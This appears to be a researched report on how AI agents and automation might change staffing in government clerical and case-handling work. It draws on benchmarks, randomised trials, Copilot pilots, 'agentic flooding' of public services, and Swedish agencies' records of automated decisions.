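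Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a version of AutomationBench with an easier measure, the share of a task's objectives that the agent completes without breaking a rule. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 42.1% of objectives at a cost of $1.32 per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 42.6% at $0.49 per task. GPT-6 Astra's similar score of 41.4% was on the harder measure, which counts only tasks completed in full. The share of objectives that agents completed was about half as large in finance tasks as in customer support and operations tasks. Assessing and paying benefits is probably more like the finance tasks.

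Another test measures whether agents follow an organisation's rules. The tasks in Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* come from eight areas of business and are graded on the final contents of the database. One task requires the agent to attach a help article to a customer's case, label it "suggested" as policy requires, and notify the customer. An agent that omits the label earns nothing, even if its message is friendly and accurate. The company launched the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), where it stressed that actions in such systems are irreversible. A payment to the wrong account is also irreversible, unlike a draft letter.

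Scores are even lower when agents are tested on complete projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often an AI agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test first came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. The projects include design and animation, so the low score is weak evidence of how well agents would handle filing or data entry.

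Reading long documents is closer to being solved, at least when the text is clean. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find one of eight similar items in long texts. The model scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, and 96.3% on texts up to twice as long. Benefit files are rarely that long, but they contain blurred photographs, missing pages and contradictory statements, none of which the test includes.

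### Randomised experiments

The Central Bank of Ireland, which regulates banks and insurers and helps set monetary policy, ran an experiment to measure how much an AI tool helps the person using it, which a capability test can't show. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports on 143 of the bank's staff, about 7% of its workforce. Each person chose to work on either documents or data and took a short test without AI. Half of them, chosen at random, then received a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The graders did not know who had used the tool.

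The documents group answered questions about an insurer's annual report on its finances and risks, a type of report that runs to about 100 pages. People with the AI tool scored 17% higher on average than those without it (2.21 out of 4, compared with 1.89) and took 34% less time (33 minutes instead of 50). The tool worked best when the answer was in one part of the document and worst when people had to gather information from throughout it.

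The quality gain may partly reflect how Fitzpatrick and colleagues worded the questions. One was whether the firm had clearly documented its organisational structure, and 35% of answers from people without AI amounted to "yes" or "no", which scored 0 or 1. Fewer than 5% of those with AI answered so briefly, because the tool tended to write more. Some of the 17% gain therefore reflects longer answers, which an instruction to give details could have produced without AI. The estimated gain also falls to about 12% after adjusting for people's backgrounds and their scores on the first test.

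People who scored in the lower half on the first test gained most, with their average score rising from 1.38 to 2.12 when they used the tool. The upper half's scores fell on the second test with or without AI, but they fell less with it. An office might therefore gain more by giving the tool to new or struggling staff than to its best caseworkers.

The data group analysed a large set of insurance figures. People with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, 12% below the 36.5 of those without it, and took about as long. The comparison group had an Excel file with pivot tables, a standard way to summarise rows of data. Many people had also chosen this task because they were good at it, and 49 of the 67 had a perfect score on the first test. These results suggest that GPT-4o was worse than a spreadsheet for skilled users, though it might have helped people who don't know how to use one.

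About a quarter of participants dropped out, and the AI tools were unavailable for up to three hours at a time during the week of the experiment. Participants also worked unsupervised and wrote down their own times. This makes the 34% result less reliable, though less so than in a survey, because both groups recorded how long a task had taken and nobody had to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

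*AI and the future of work*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, describes a pilot study with 500 people. The institute recruited them online to represent British workers, so few of them can have been civil servants. It chose four activities that are common across occupations in O*NET, designed a task for each, and randomly chose who could use a leading language model from early 2025. People with the model scored 25% higher on average, but the difference in how long the tasks took was not statistically significant.

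The results behind that average varied widely between tasks. AI raised quality by 22% on a task about monitoring processes and by 23% on one about technical drafting, but made neither faster. On a task about explaining information to others, it cut the time by 42% but did not improve quality. It had no measurable effect on a task about planning and organising work, which called for a strategic proposal with no single right answer. Explaining information resembles the clerical work of answering letters and telling people what a decision means. If the results carry over, AI would speed up the work of an enquiries team but might not help a team that plans services.

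AI models did most of the grading in this study. The institute compared their grades with those of human graders and found strong agreement on three tasks and somewhat weaker agreement on the planning task. It described the results as preliminary because the sample was small. Neither experiment included the routine processing that fills most of a clerk's day, such as checking a form against a register.

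In a third experiment, *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, Leigh and Wong (2024) planned to give 10 to 20 Australian public servants four fictional tasks each, with AI allowed on two of them and a limit of 30 minutes per task. Senior public servants from outside the study would mark the answers. Having everyone work both with and without AI removes differences in ability between the groups, but a trial this small could detect only very large effects. The registry entry, from September 2024, lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results.

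### Pilots of office assistants

The pilots are much larger than the experiments, and politicians quote them more often. In the last three months of 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Excel and Teams. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a 37-hour week. The figure came from a survey of users. The trial had no comparison group without Copilot, and nobody timed the users' work.

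The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot over the same months, with 1,000 licences, most of which went to volunteers. The department ran a survey and asked people to keep diaries of what they used Copilot for and how long it took. It also watched a small number of staff do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Most users were satisfied and many reported saving time, but the department found no firm evidence that Copilot had made it more productive.

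The observed tasks help explain why. People with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than people without it. They also wrote better emails, but saved very little time. They made slides faster but less accurately. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, although staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on this. This matches the Irish experiment, where AI improved work on documents but worsened work with data. The samples were too small to give reliable percentages.

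The Australian government had tried Copilot earlier, from January to June 2024, with about 7,600 staff in some 60 agencies. In the trial's survey, 69% of respondents said it made them faster and 61% said it improved their work. Some estimated it saved up to an hour on tasks such as summarising information or preparing a first draft. The Australian Treasury ran a separate 14-week trial with 218 staff that year and surveyed them before and afterwards. Comparing the two surveys showed that staff used Copilot less often than they had expected to.

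A French government trial of an AI assistant in 2026 found smaller savings, with about 12% less time spent on writing and 16% less on summarising. These percentages apply only to those tasks, so an official who spends a quarter of the week writing would save 3% of the week, or a little over an hour. That is about half of what British users reported. The French trial used a more recent model, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain the smaller effect. However, the trial did not assign the assistant at random, so the people who used it may have differed from those who did not.

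| Trial | People | Comparison | How it measured time | AI used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 143 central bank staff | Random group without AI | Participants noted their own times | GPT-4o (2024) |
| AI Security Institute | 500 people recruited online | Random group without AI | Total time on each task | Model from early 2025 |
| Leigh and Wong | 10–20 public servants (planned) | Same people without AI | Not an outcome; graders marked quality | Tools of 2024 |
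| UK government | 20,000 civil servants | None | Users' estimates | Copilot, late 2024 |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | A few non-users on observed tasks | Diaries and observation | Copilot, late 2024 |
| Australian government | About 7,600 staff | None | Users' estimates | Copilot, early 2024 |
| Australian Treasury | 218 staff | Same staff before the trial | Surveys | Copilot, mid-2024 |

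### Why self-reported minutes mislead

A person who says that Copilot saved 20 minutes on a report is comparing the time it took with a guess at how long it would have taken without Copilot. People are not good at this sort of estimate, and an assistant makes it harder because it removes the most noticeable part of the work. Users tend to remember that a draft appeared in ten seconds and forget the time they spent rewording the request, correcting the tone and checking doubtful figures.

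Self-reported time savings may include time on work that nobody would have done without AI. Suppose an official uses Copilot to write up a meeting for which she would previously have taken no minutes. She reports saving 30 minutes because typing them up herself would have taken that long. The minutes may be useful, but they haven't shortened her working day, and she may now spend time correcting them.

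Copilot can create extra work for the colleagues of the person using it. If it helps one official turn three lines into two pages, the ten colleagues who receive them spend longer reading. The writer reports saving time, but the readers don't report the extra minutes because they have no reason to connect them with Copilot.

Surveys also tend to reach the most enthusiastic users. Volunteers expect to benefit from the tool, and people who gave up on it after a week have little reason to respond. If half the users answer and report saving an average of 26 minutes, while the other half saved nothing, the true average is 13 minutes. A pilot can reduce this problem by issuing licences at random and following everyone who received one, including those who stopped using the tool.

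These errors can understate the gain as well as overstate it. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that many participants had spent time experimenting with the tool and checking its answers against the document, and suspected that the 34% therefore understated the possible gain. Staff who are new to a tool are slower with it than they will be in a year. Still, most of the problems with surveys inflate the result, and the only pilot here that compared diaries with observed work found that the two methods gave different results for data analysis.

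An agency could avoid the question by measuring its output. If an office handles 5,000 applications a month with the same staff and error rate before and after it introduces an assistant, the assistant has not made it more productive, however many minutes staff report saving. The agency would need to compare the office with a similar one without the assistant to rule out other causes, such as a month of unusually difficult cases. Benefit and licensing offices are well placed to do this because they already count cases. The Copilot pilots mostly covered general office work, where a unit of output is much harder to define.

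### Older models in the trials

Most of these trials used AI from 2024 or early 2025, since it takes time to recruit people, grade their answers and publish the results. GPT-4o, the model in the Irish experiment, had a win rate of 12.5% on GDPval. At that rate, according to the formula of Patwardhan and colleagues, a professional who tried the model first would take an expected 464 minutes on a task that takes 404 without AI. A model saves time on these tasks if its win rate is above about 28%. GPT-5 reached 39%, and GPT-5.4 was far above the threshold.

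Models have also improved on the weaknesses that the trials found. Irish staff got poor results from GPT-4o when they needed information from several parts of a document, but GPT-6 Astra almost never fails to find items in much longer texts. The data task might also turn out differently if it were repeated, since current models can write and run a program to do a calculation instead of predicting the answer in words. The 12% loss in quality therefore does not show that AI is bad at data analysis in late 2026.

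In the 2024 trials, Copilot mainly gave people a draft or a summary, whereas an agent could also save time on the later steps. The AI Security Institute plans to test agents on its tasks with very little human help. No trial described here measured how using agents affects a government office.

Better models don't remove every limit found in the pilots. Treasury staff used Copilot less than they had planned, and a more capable version may not change the habits of people who can't see where it fits into their job. The old trials understate what the software can do now, but it's less clear how much they underestimate the benefit to offices.

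### Reliability over millions of cases

A test with a few hundred tasks can't show that a model's error rate is low enough for a large agency. Suppose that a model completed all 220 of GDPval's graded tasks without a serious mistake. Its true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would make nearly 2 million serious mistakes a year if it handled the 143 million complex transactions that UK central government processes annually. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, an agency would need about 30,000 cases in a row without a serious mistake.

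Errors also accumulate from step to step. A claim passes through about eight steps from receipt to filing. If software gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nothing catches its mistakes, it will handle only 92% of claims correctly. This is one reason models that write excellent documents can score below 50% on AutomationBench.

The tasks in a test may not resemble the cases an agency handles. Test designers need tasks with a clear right answer, so they supply complete information, which real applicants often don't. The mix of cases also changes when the law or the economy changes. A model that decided 99% of last year's claims correctly may do worse on claims for a new allowance.

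The distribution of errors matters as much as their number. Ten clerks who each get 2% of their cases wrong make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice some of them. A single model may make the same mistake every time it processes one employer's payslip format, so every claimant who works for that employer gets the wrong amount. The repetition makes the fault easier to correct once someone has found it, but the office may have paid thousands of people incorrectly by then.

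Zapier reports that AutomationBench scores usually vary by less than 1% between runs, but a model could fail different tasks each time and still get the same total score. If an agency used such a model, two applicants with identical circumstances might get different decisions, which wouldn't happen with software that applies fixed rules.

An agency can only find out how well an AI system handles its cases by trying the system on them. It can run the software alongside its clerks for several months, compare their decisions, and have an experienced official decide the cases on which they disagree, without knowing which decision came from the software. That official should also check a sample of the cases on which they agree, because the clerk and the software may both have accepted the same false document.

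## How time saved becomes fewer posts, or does not

Once an agency knows how much time its software saves, it can work out how many posts it needs from an identity:

posts = cases × staff minutes per case ÷ paid minutes per post

Suppose a benefit office receives 2 million claims a year, spends 50 minutes of staff time on each, and gets 100,000 working minutes a year (about 1,670 hours) from each full-time employee. It needs 1,000 posts. If software cuts the time per claim by 20%, to 40 minutes, the office needs 800. If claims then rise by 25%, to 2.5 million, it needs 1,000 again. Claims would have to rise by only 6.4% to cancel a 6% saving in time per claim, but they would have to double to cancel a 50% saving.

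The identity gives the number of posts an office needs to keep up with its work. The government may pay for more or fewer than that, and if it pays for fewer, the queue grows.

Staff minutes include the time people spend checking the software's work. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, model private firms that give a task to AI only if computing, review and correction together cost less than having a person do it. In the benefit office, software might take over 20 of the 50 minutes but add 10 minutes of checking, which produces the 20% cut. If checking took 15 minutes, the cut would be 10% and the office would still need 900 posts.

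### Small savings spread over many people

Users in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported saving 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a 437-minute working day. If seventeen people each save 26 minutes, they save 442 minutes in total, just over one person's working day. Sixteen of them could therefore do the work of all seventeen, but only if they can take over each other's tasks.

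Managers often can't turn saved time into fewer posts. Ten offices with ten staff each would save almost six posts' worth of time in total, but no single office would save more than 0.6 of a post. To cut a post, managers would have to merge offices, move work between them or reduce somebody's hours. Ledingham and colleagues assume that a post disappears only when AI can do most of it, citing the difficulty of combining several partial jobs into one. In the jobs they expected to survive with some tasks automated, AI would free a median of 31% of working time. At that rate, four people with interchangeable work would together save enough time to free a post.

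Case handling is easier to pool than most office work. If claims arrive in a single queue and any trained clerk can take the next one, small time savings add up across hundreds of people. A policy adviser who finishes a briefing early can't take over half of a colleague's negotiation. An hour saved is therefore more likely to eliminate a post in a claims centre than in a ministry's headquarters. But the 26-minute figure may not apply to claims centres, since only 14 of the survey's 7,115 responses came from administrative assistants, the lowest grade.

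### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists usually separate three effects of automation on the demand for workers. Machines or software take over tasks that people used to do, an effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call displacement. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Automation lowers costs, so a firm can cut its prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that remain. New tasks also appear in which people do better than machines, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

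Displacement can outweigh reinstatement and productivity growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Over longer periods, new kinds of work have been a major source of jobs. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that had emerged since 1940.

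Much of the job growth came from new employers. Esposito and Zhang report that between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year in the United States, while existing firms lost a net of almost a million. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 had 42% of all payroll jobs. Esposito and Zhang found no sign up to early 2026 that industries more exposed to language models were losing or creating jobs at a different rate, but their model predicts the same pattern when firms adopt AI gradually.

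New firms can hire workers whom older firms no longer need, but nobody can found a rival pension agency to hire displaced clerks. Agencies do gain new tasks, such as checking AI decisions or detecting forged documents, but these become posts only if someone approves the budget. Any work that displaced clerks find in the private sector would not restore public employment.

The productivity effect is also weaker in government. A bakery that halves its costs can lower its prices and sell more bread, but a licensing agency can't sell twice as many driving licences this way, because the law determines who needs one and how often they must renew it. Most benefits are free to claim, so the number of claims depends mainly on the rules, the economy and how much effort a claim takes.

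### Why a government may keep the staff

Even when demand stays the same, managers may have good uses for the time saved. If the benefit office has a backlog of 500,000 claims and keeps all 1,000 staff after the 20% saving, it can handle 2.5 million claims a year, which is 500,000 more than it receives and enough to clear the backlog in a year. During that year the saving shortens waits, and the 200 posts become surplus only after the backlog is cleared.

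The value of better service is hard to measure. If caseworkers use the time saved to telephone applicants about missing papers, fewer people lose money they are entitled to. But the office sells nothing, so its accounts show no gain, and the finance ministry sees the same number of decisions and the same wage bill.

The Committee of Public Accounts' *Government services* (2025) found that most UK departments did not understand the costs of their services well enough, and that the Civil Service had no standard policy on recording staff time. Schools and hospitals can compare their costs with those of similar institutions, but a central department that is the only provider of a service cannot. Old computer systems make the data harder to extract, and staff spend extra time working around them. A department that has not measured how long its cases take will struggle to show that software has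 saved time, or to defend its staff if someone assumes that it has.

### Time saved and money saved

A cash-releasing saving lowers the budget. The UK government's *10 Year Efficiency Projections* define it as producing the same output at a lower cost, and distinguish it from savings in which the same spending produces more. *The Government Efficiency Framework*, the government's guide to counting savings, gives the example of a call centre that automates the logging and sorting of queries and still handles 5,000 a day with half the staff. If the centre kept everyone and answered 10,000 queries a day, it would be equally productive, but its budget would not fall.

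Cutting 200 posts in the benefit office would save £6.8 million a year at the 2024 Civil Service median salary of £33,980, which Ledingham and colleagues cite. Pension and National Insurance contributions can add up to 40%, which would bring the saving to as much as £9.5 million. If the office keeps the 200 people, it saves none of this and still has to pay for the software.

Public announcements often blur the distinction. A UK government press release described the Copilot trial's result as giving 1,130 people a full year back, every year, for "higher-value tasks". The figure is roughly what 20,000 users would save at 13 days each. This is reallocated time, and the press release did not propose removing 1,130 posts. The UK government's *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025) includes both kinds of saving in its total, so readers can't tell from it how far budgets fell.

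A department can also save money by doing less. The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) count this separately, as stopping activities. If an office closes its telephone line and cuts the 50 people who answered it, it saves their salaries without becoming more efficient.

### Cutting posts through attrition

Civil service law often makes dismissal difficult, and redundancy usually involves consultation and compensation. Governments that want fewer staff therefore often rely on attrition. Suppose 7% of an office's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them. Its 1,000 employees fall to 930 after one year and 865 after two. It reaches 850, a cut of 15%, after about two years and three months:

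0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865, and 0.93^2.24 ≈ 0.85

A 20% cut would take just over three years. If the office replaced half of those who leave, the 15% cut would take about four and a half years.

Cutting posts through attrition avoids layoffs but reduces hiring, which hurts school-leavers and others who would have applied for the junior posts. People may also leave teams where the software has not saved time. The office then has to redeploy staff, and a filing clerk may need months of training before she can decide claims.

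Attrition continues whether or not the software is ready. If the software has cut minutes per claim by only 6% after two years, the benefit office needs 940 people and has 865. Another 75 people would have handled about 160,000 claims a year, which are added to the backlog instead.

### AI on the applicant's side

Applicants and claimants can use AI too. A chatbot can tell someone which benefit to claim, explain a refusal and write the appeal. If it makes claiming easier, more people will claim. Easier access has had this effect before. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an app in Boston that raised requests for municipal services by 33%.

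Their study, published in August 2026, documents 84 cases in 11 countries in which AI appears to have increased the work of a public body. They call this "agentic flooding", although in most cases a person pasted a chatbot's text into a form or letter. About 60% of the cases involved more requests, 90% involved more complex ones, and half involved both. In the staffing identity, more requests raise the number of cases, and longer letters raise the minutes per case. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

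Schmitz and colleagues used AI models to help collect the cases, covering 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. A model with web search first suggested 2,288 services that might have had such a surge, and a human reviewer, the study's first author, removed 78. For each remaining service, one model searched for evidence and filled in a standard record, and a second call to a model reviewed the record sceptically, for up to five rounds. The first author then decided whether to include the case.

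A case counted only if AI could plausibly have made requests to the service easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and a public body or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Officials made this attribution in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Fewer than one in twenty candidates met all three conditions.

This method can find examples but can't show how common they are or how much of the extra work AI caused. Officials may blame chatbots for a surge caused by a change in the law. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures on volume over time, and in some of these the rise began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The study may also miss many cases, because an official can recognise a chatbot's style in a ten-page complaint but not in a tick-box form.

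The cases are also not typical of clerical work. The largest group, 19, came from courts and legal services, and nine came from benefits and social protection. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate and expect the greatest risk in services that offer people money but used to deter them with difficult paperwork, such as tax returns and court claims.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people without a lawyer brought 16.8% of US federal civil cases in the 2025 financial year, excluding cases brought by prisoners, up from a long-term average of about 11%. The increase came in types of case that depend on a clear written account, such as consumer credit disputes, and not in patent cases. By mid-2025, filings and other entries in the first 180 days of cases brought without a lawyer had risen by 158% from their average before capable chatbots.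 In a sample of complaints, the share flagged by an AI-text detector rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy call their own work descriptive because everyone gained access to the chatbots at once, leaving no comparison group. *The New Pro Se*, an analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise that persisted after adjusting for earlier trends. The rise is therefore less likely to be a continuation of an old trend, but other changes after 2022 could also have contributed. AI probably contributed, given the detector results and the types of case that grew.

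Only Congress can add federal judgeships, so a surge in cases increases the existing judges' workload rather than the number of posts.

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which rules on workplace disputes, estimates that its workload has risen by 70% in three years. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* reports that AI-assisted claims were one of the causes. To absorb such an increase without more staff, a tribunal would have to spend 41% less time on the same amount of work.

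### Whether agents can absorb the extra work

The opposing view is that governments can use the same technology to handle the extra requests. An agent can read a 4,000-page submission in minutes and pick out the few points that matter. In 21 of the 84 cases, public bodies had introduced AI tools in response, for example to detect false medical certificates in Brazil. Most of these tools handled a single step. Schmitz and colleagues think wider use of agents could let an office process many more cases, but they found no precedent for it.

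Redesigning a service can remove the work altogether. TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services*, an article from a Dutch research organisation, points out that nobody has to file a claim if the government pays a benefit automatically to everyone who qualifies. Automatic payment needs reliable records of who qualifies and often a change in the law, so it can take years. The redesigns in the 84 cases were all small.

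In the tests described earlier, an agent's attempt at an office task cost about a dollar, while ten minutes of a civil servant's time costs about £3.40 at the median salary, before pension contributions. Checking an agent's work can therefore cost more than the work itself, so agents can handle a large surge in cases at little cost only if most cases need no human review.

Those who expect job cuts also point to budget pressure. The UK Treasury wants departments to find efficiencies of at least 1% a year, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury seeks technical efficiencies of ‘at least 1% a year’ from departments*. The same article describes a £3.25 billion fund whose first allocations support both AI projects and voluntary redundancy. Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*, reports that the government expects digital technology and AI to save £45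 billion a year. A finance ministry that is already counting on savings is unlikely to let departments use all the freed time to improve services.

But cuts may not last. In *Can AI replace government jobs?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, doubts whether the Dutch government will meet its target of 25,000 fewer posts. She notes that more hiring followed earlier cuts, and that AI can create work for government when people use agents to file complaints.

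The two views differ mainly on whether staff time per case will fall faster than demand rises. The table shows how many posts the benefit office, which starts with 1,000, would need under different combinations of time per case and demand.

| Cut in staff minutes per case | Demand unchanged | Demand up 25% | Demand up 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 940 | 1,175 | 1,598 |
| 20% | 800 | 1,000 | 1,360 |
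| 50% | 500 | 625 | 850 |

If the time savings were the size of those reported for Copilot, the office would need more staff than before after even a modest rise in demand. If AI agents halved the time per case, it would need fewer staff even after a surge like the Fair Work Commission's. The most useful evidence would therefore be the share of cases that an agency closes without any human work, and whether that share is as high for the longer, more complicated requests that applicants now write with AI.

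Budget rules also affect the number of posts. If an agency's funding rises with its caseload, extra claims bring extra posts. If the government fixes the budget in advance, posts can fall while demand rises, and applicants wait longer.

Governments can also reduce demand directly. In 14 of the 84 cases they made it harder to submit requests, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Because these measures are much quicker to introduce than a redesigned service, an unprepared government may choose them first. If a new fee deters a fifth of an office's applicants, the office needs a fifth fewer staff, which looks the same in employment figures as a 20% saving from automation.

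## Operating records of agencies that automated case handling

Swedish state agencies have used software to decide cases since the 1970s, so their records are better evidence of how automation affects staffing than estimates or short trials. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) covers 13 agencies, which together made about 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. The agencies automated 121 million of these, or 82%, with no official examining the case. None of the decisions involved AI.

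### Automated decisions in Swedish state agencies

The audit office's full report, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (Riksrevisionen, 2020), describes how the systems work. The software runs a series of programmed checks on each case and issues the decision if the case passes them all. If the case fails a check, a caseworker either decides it or corrects the problem and sends the case back through the checks.

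The agencies had automated 112 kinds of decision, 97 of them since 2000. Software alone decided less than 20% of cases for several kinds and 100% for others, and the average across kinds was 69%. Its share of all cases was higher, at 88%, because the kinds that agencies automated first tend to have the most cases.

Riksrevisionen closely examined decisions on parental benefit, individual income tax, and the learner's permits people need before getting a driving licence.

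| | Decisions in 2019 | Decided by software alone | Staff | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit | 3.3 million | 56% | 19% fewer caseworkers since 2014 | Down 27% since automation |
| Income tax | 6.7 million | 90% | 900–1,100 FTE in 2019 | Down 35% since 2015 |
| Learner's permits | 353,000 | 56% | About 70 FTE since 2011 | Down 31% since 2011 |

Parental benefit is the clearest case of automation reducing staff. The Social Insurance Agency automated it in January 2014. The software checks the parent's insurance status, income and right to benefit for the child, and whether another benefit covers the same days. It can only approve claims, so a caseworker decides every full or partial refusal.

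Between 2014 and 2019, the share of decisions that software made alone doubled from 28% to 56%. The number of decisions rose by 27%, partly because parents changed how they applied, while the number of caseworkers fell by 19%. The agency therefore needed about 36% fewer caseworkers per decision (0.81 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 0.64), but total caseworker numbers fell by only a little over half as much because there were more decisions to make. The growth in online applications, from 89% to 99% of the total between 2013 and 2019, may also explain some of the drop in caseworkers per decision.

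The Tax Agency probably automated its first income tax returns in the 1980s. In 2019, software could not finish 10% of returns, or roughly 700,000, and the agency still needed about a thousand full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff. If those staff did nothing but work on the unfinished returns, each return took them an average of nearly two and a half hours. About 340 of the FTE dealt with faulty forms and notes that taxpayers had written in a free-text box. The agency estimates that paper returns have five times as many form-filling errors as digital ones.

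The cost of handling individuals' returns fell from SEK 1.3 billion in 2012 to SEK 650 million in 2019, probably because the Tax Agency had moved staff to company returns and changed how it recorded costs, rather than because of automation. Riksrevisionen could not find out how much each change contributed to the fall.

The Transport Agency kept about 70 full-time equivalent staff on learner's permits from 2011 to 2019 while the number of cases rose by 32%. At the 2011 ratio of staff to cases, it would have needed about 92. The automated share hardly changed after 2012, so caseworkers' own caseload must have grown almost as fast as the total. Some of their cases are unnecessary because the software sends them applicants with certain medical diagnoses that are not grounds for refusal. The department said it had lacked the resources to automate more.

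The Transport Agency also no longer has enough caseworkers to process all applications by hand if the software fails. When the system ran slowly in 2019, long queues built up.

### Errors that nobody looked for

Riksrevisionen mainly criticized the agencies for seldom checking whether their software's decisions were correct, though they tested the software itself thoroughly. Software can apply every rule properly and still pay the wrong amount if the applicant's information is false.

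In 2016 the Social Insurance Agency checked 1,000 random parental benefit cases. It found errors in 10% of the cases, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. Only some of the errors were honest mistakes. The agency had known for years that some parents claimed benefit for days they worked, and it had planned extra checks since 2014. In 2020 it still had no permanent random or risk-based checks. A review of 10,000 cases, due in April 2020, was unfinished that October.

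The Tax Agency selected risky returns for caseworkers to examine, but it selected too few, and caseworkers skipped some of them. The Transport Agency made no such checks on learner's permits and had no plans to start, partly because staff thought data law restricted them.

Riksrevisionen, the Swedish National Audit Office, warned that agencies might have cut manual checks too far. Lower staffing figures may therefore partly reflect less checking for errors. Automation did make treatment more equal, since every case goes through the same programmed checks.

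### Social assistance in Trelleborg

Social assistance is harder to automate. Swedish municipalities pay it to people who have no other way to support themselves, and caseworkers have considerable discretion. Trelleborg, a town of about 40,000 people in the far south, was the first municipality to let software decide some of these claims.

AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* describes how automated welfare applications work in Sweden. First-time applicants meet a caseworker and then have to reapply every month. If they reapply online, they enter their income and expenses, and robotic process automation (RPA) software compares these with the previous month's. The software also fetches tax, income and student loan records from a database that combines information from seven agencies. It then makes a decision, unless the applicant's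 situation has changed significantly, in which case it sends the application to a caseworker.

Ranerup and Henriksen interviewed eight politicians, managers and caseworkers in Trelleborg in 2017 for *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*. They report that the software also made the payment. Caseworkers still handled refusals and judged whether an applicant was willing to look for work, and the formal decision depended on that judgment.

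By August 2017, the software was handling about 70% of applications with caseworkers' help, and it made the decision in 41% of those, or about 29% of all applications. Municipal documents projected that the share would grow, but AlgorithmWatch reported in early 2020 that the software was handling only about one in three reapplications.

A manager told AlgorithmWatch that decisions that once took up to two days now took less than a minute. But Ranerup and Henriksen cite a municipal report that 97% of applicants in Trelleborg got a decision within a day in 2015, two years before the software began deciding these claims. The municipality had already introduced an online form and simplified the procedure. Instead of asking every applicant for bank statements, it normally checked one application in ten. These changes probably shortened the wait more than the software did.

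The usual staffing figure for Trelleborg is a fall from 11 caseworkers to three, which the Eticas Foundation takes from an earlier AlgorithmWatch publication. The software is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Eight posts amount to about 13,400 hours of work a year. UiPath, which supplied the software, says the department received more than 300 applications a month. At 300 a month, the software would have had to save 3.7 hours of staff time on each application to replace all eight posts. Trelleborg had also moved these claims from social services to its labour market department, so some of the eight caseworkers may have been working elsewhere in the municipality.

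A journalist obtained the program's code after a court ruled that it was a public document. The code contained 136,000 lines of rules and the names and social security numbers of about 250 people.

### Why other municipalities struggled to copy it

Fourteen municipalities joined a publicly funded project to spread the Trelleborg model. *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("The technology is the easy part"; Svensson, 2019), a study partly funded by a social workers' union, surveyed all 290 Swedish municipalities. It found that 86 had an online application form for social assistance, 16 used software robots to process the claims, and one let the robot decide them.

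Municipalities have to introduce the online form before the robot, because the robot needs data in fixed fields. Many had bought the form and their case system from different companies, and the two did not connect. In some offices, caseworkers printed out the online applications and typed them into the case system. Some contracts ran for 10 to 20 years. One project leader told Svensson that the municipality had locked itself into a bad solution.

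Programmers had to learn how caseworkers handled claims, usually by watching and interviewing them. Several municipalities found that suppliers did not understand social work. Turnover was high in some offices, where staff saw social assistance as a job to leave after a year or two.

Kungsbacka had worse trouble when it introduced the model in 2018. AlgorithmWatch reports that 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, and most did not return. They feared that moving claims to the labour market department would lead the municipality to overlook matters such as a child's welfare. They also doubted that automated decisions were legal, since most authorities believed that municipalities, unlike state agencies, could not delegate decisions to software.

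Even Trelleborg had too few cases to keep the cost per decision low. It planned to spend another SEK 600,000 on improving the software in 2018. With about 1,000 automated decisions a year, that would be roughly SEK 600 per decision, three times the full administrative cost of a parental benefit decision. Trelleborg wanted other municipalities to bring in their cases and share the cost.

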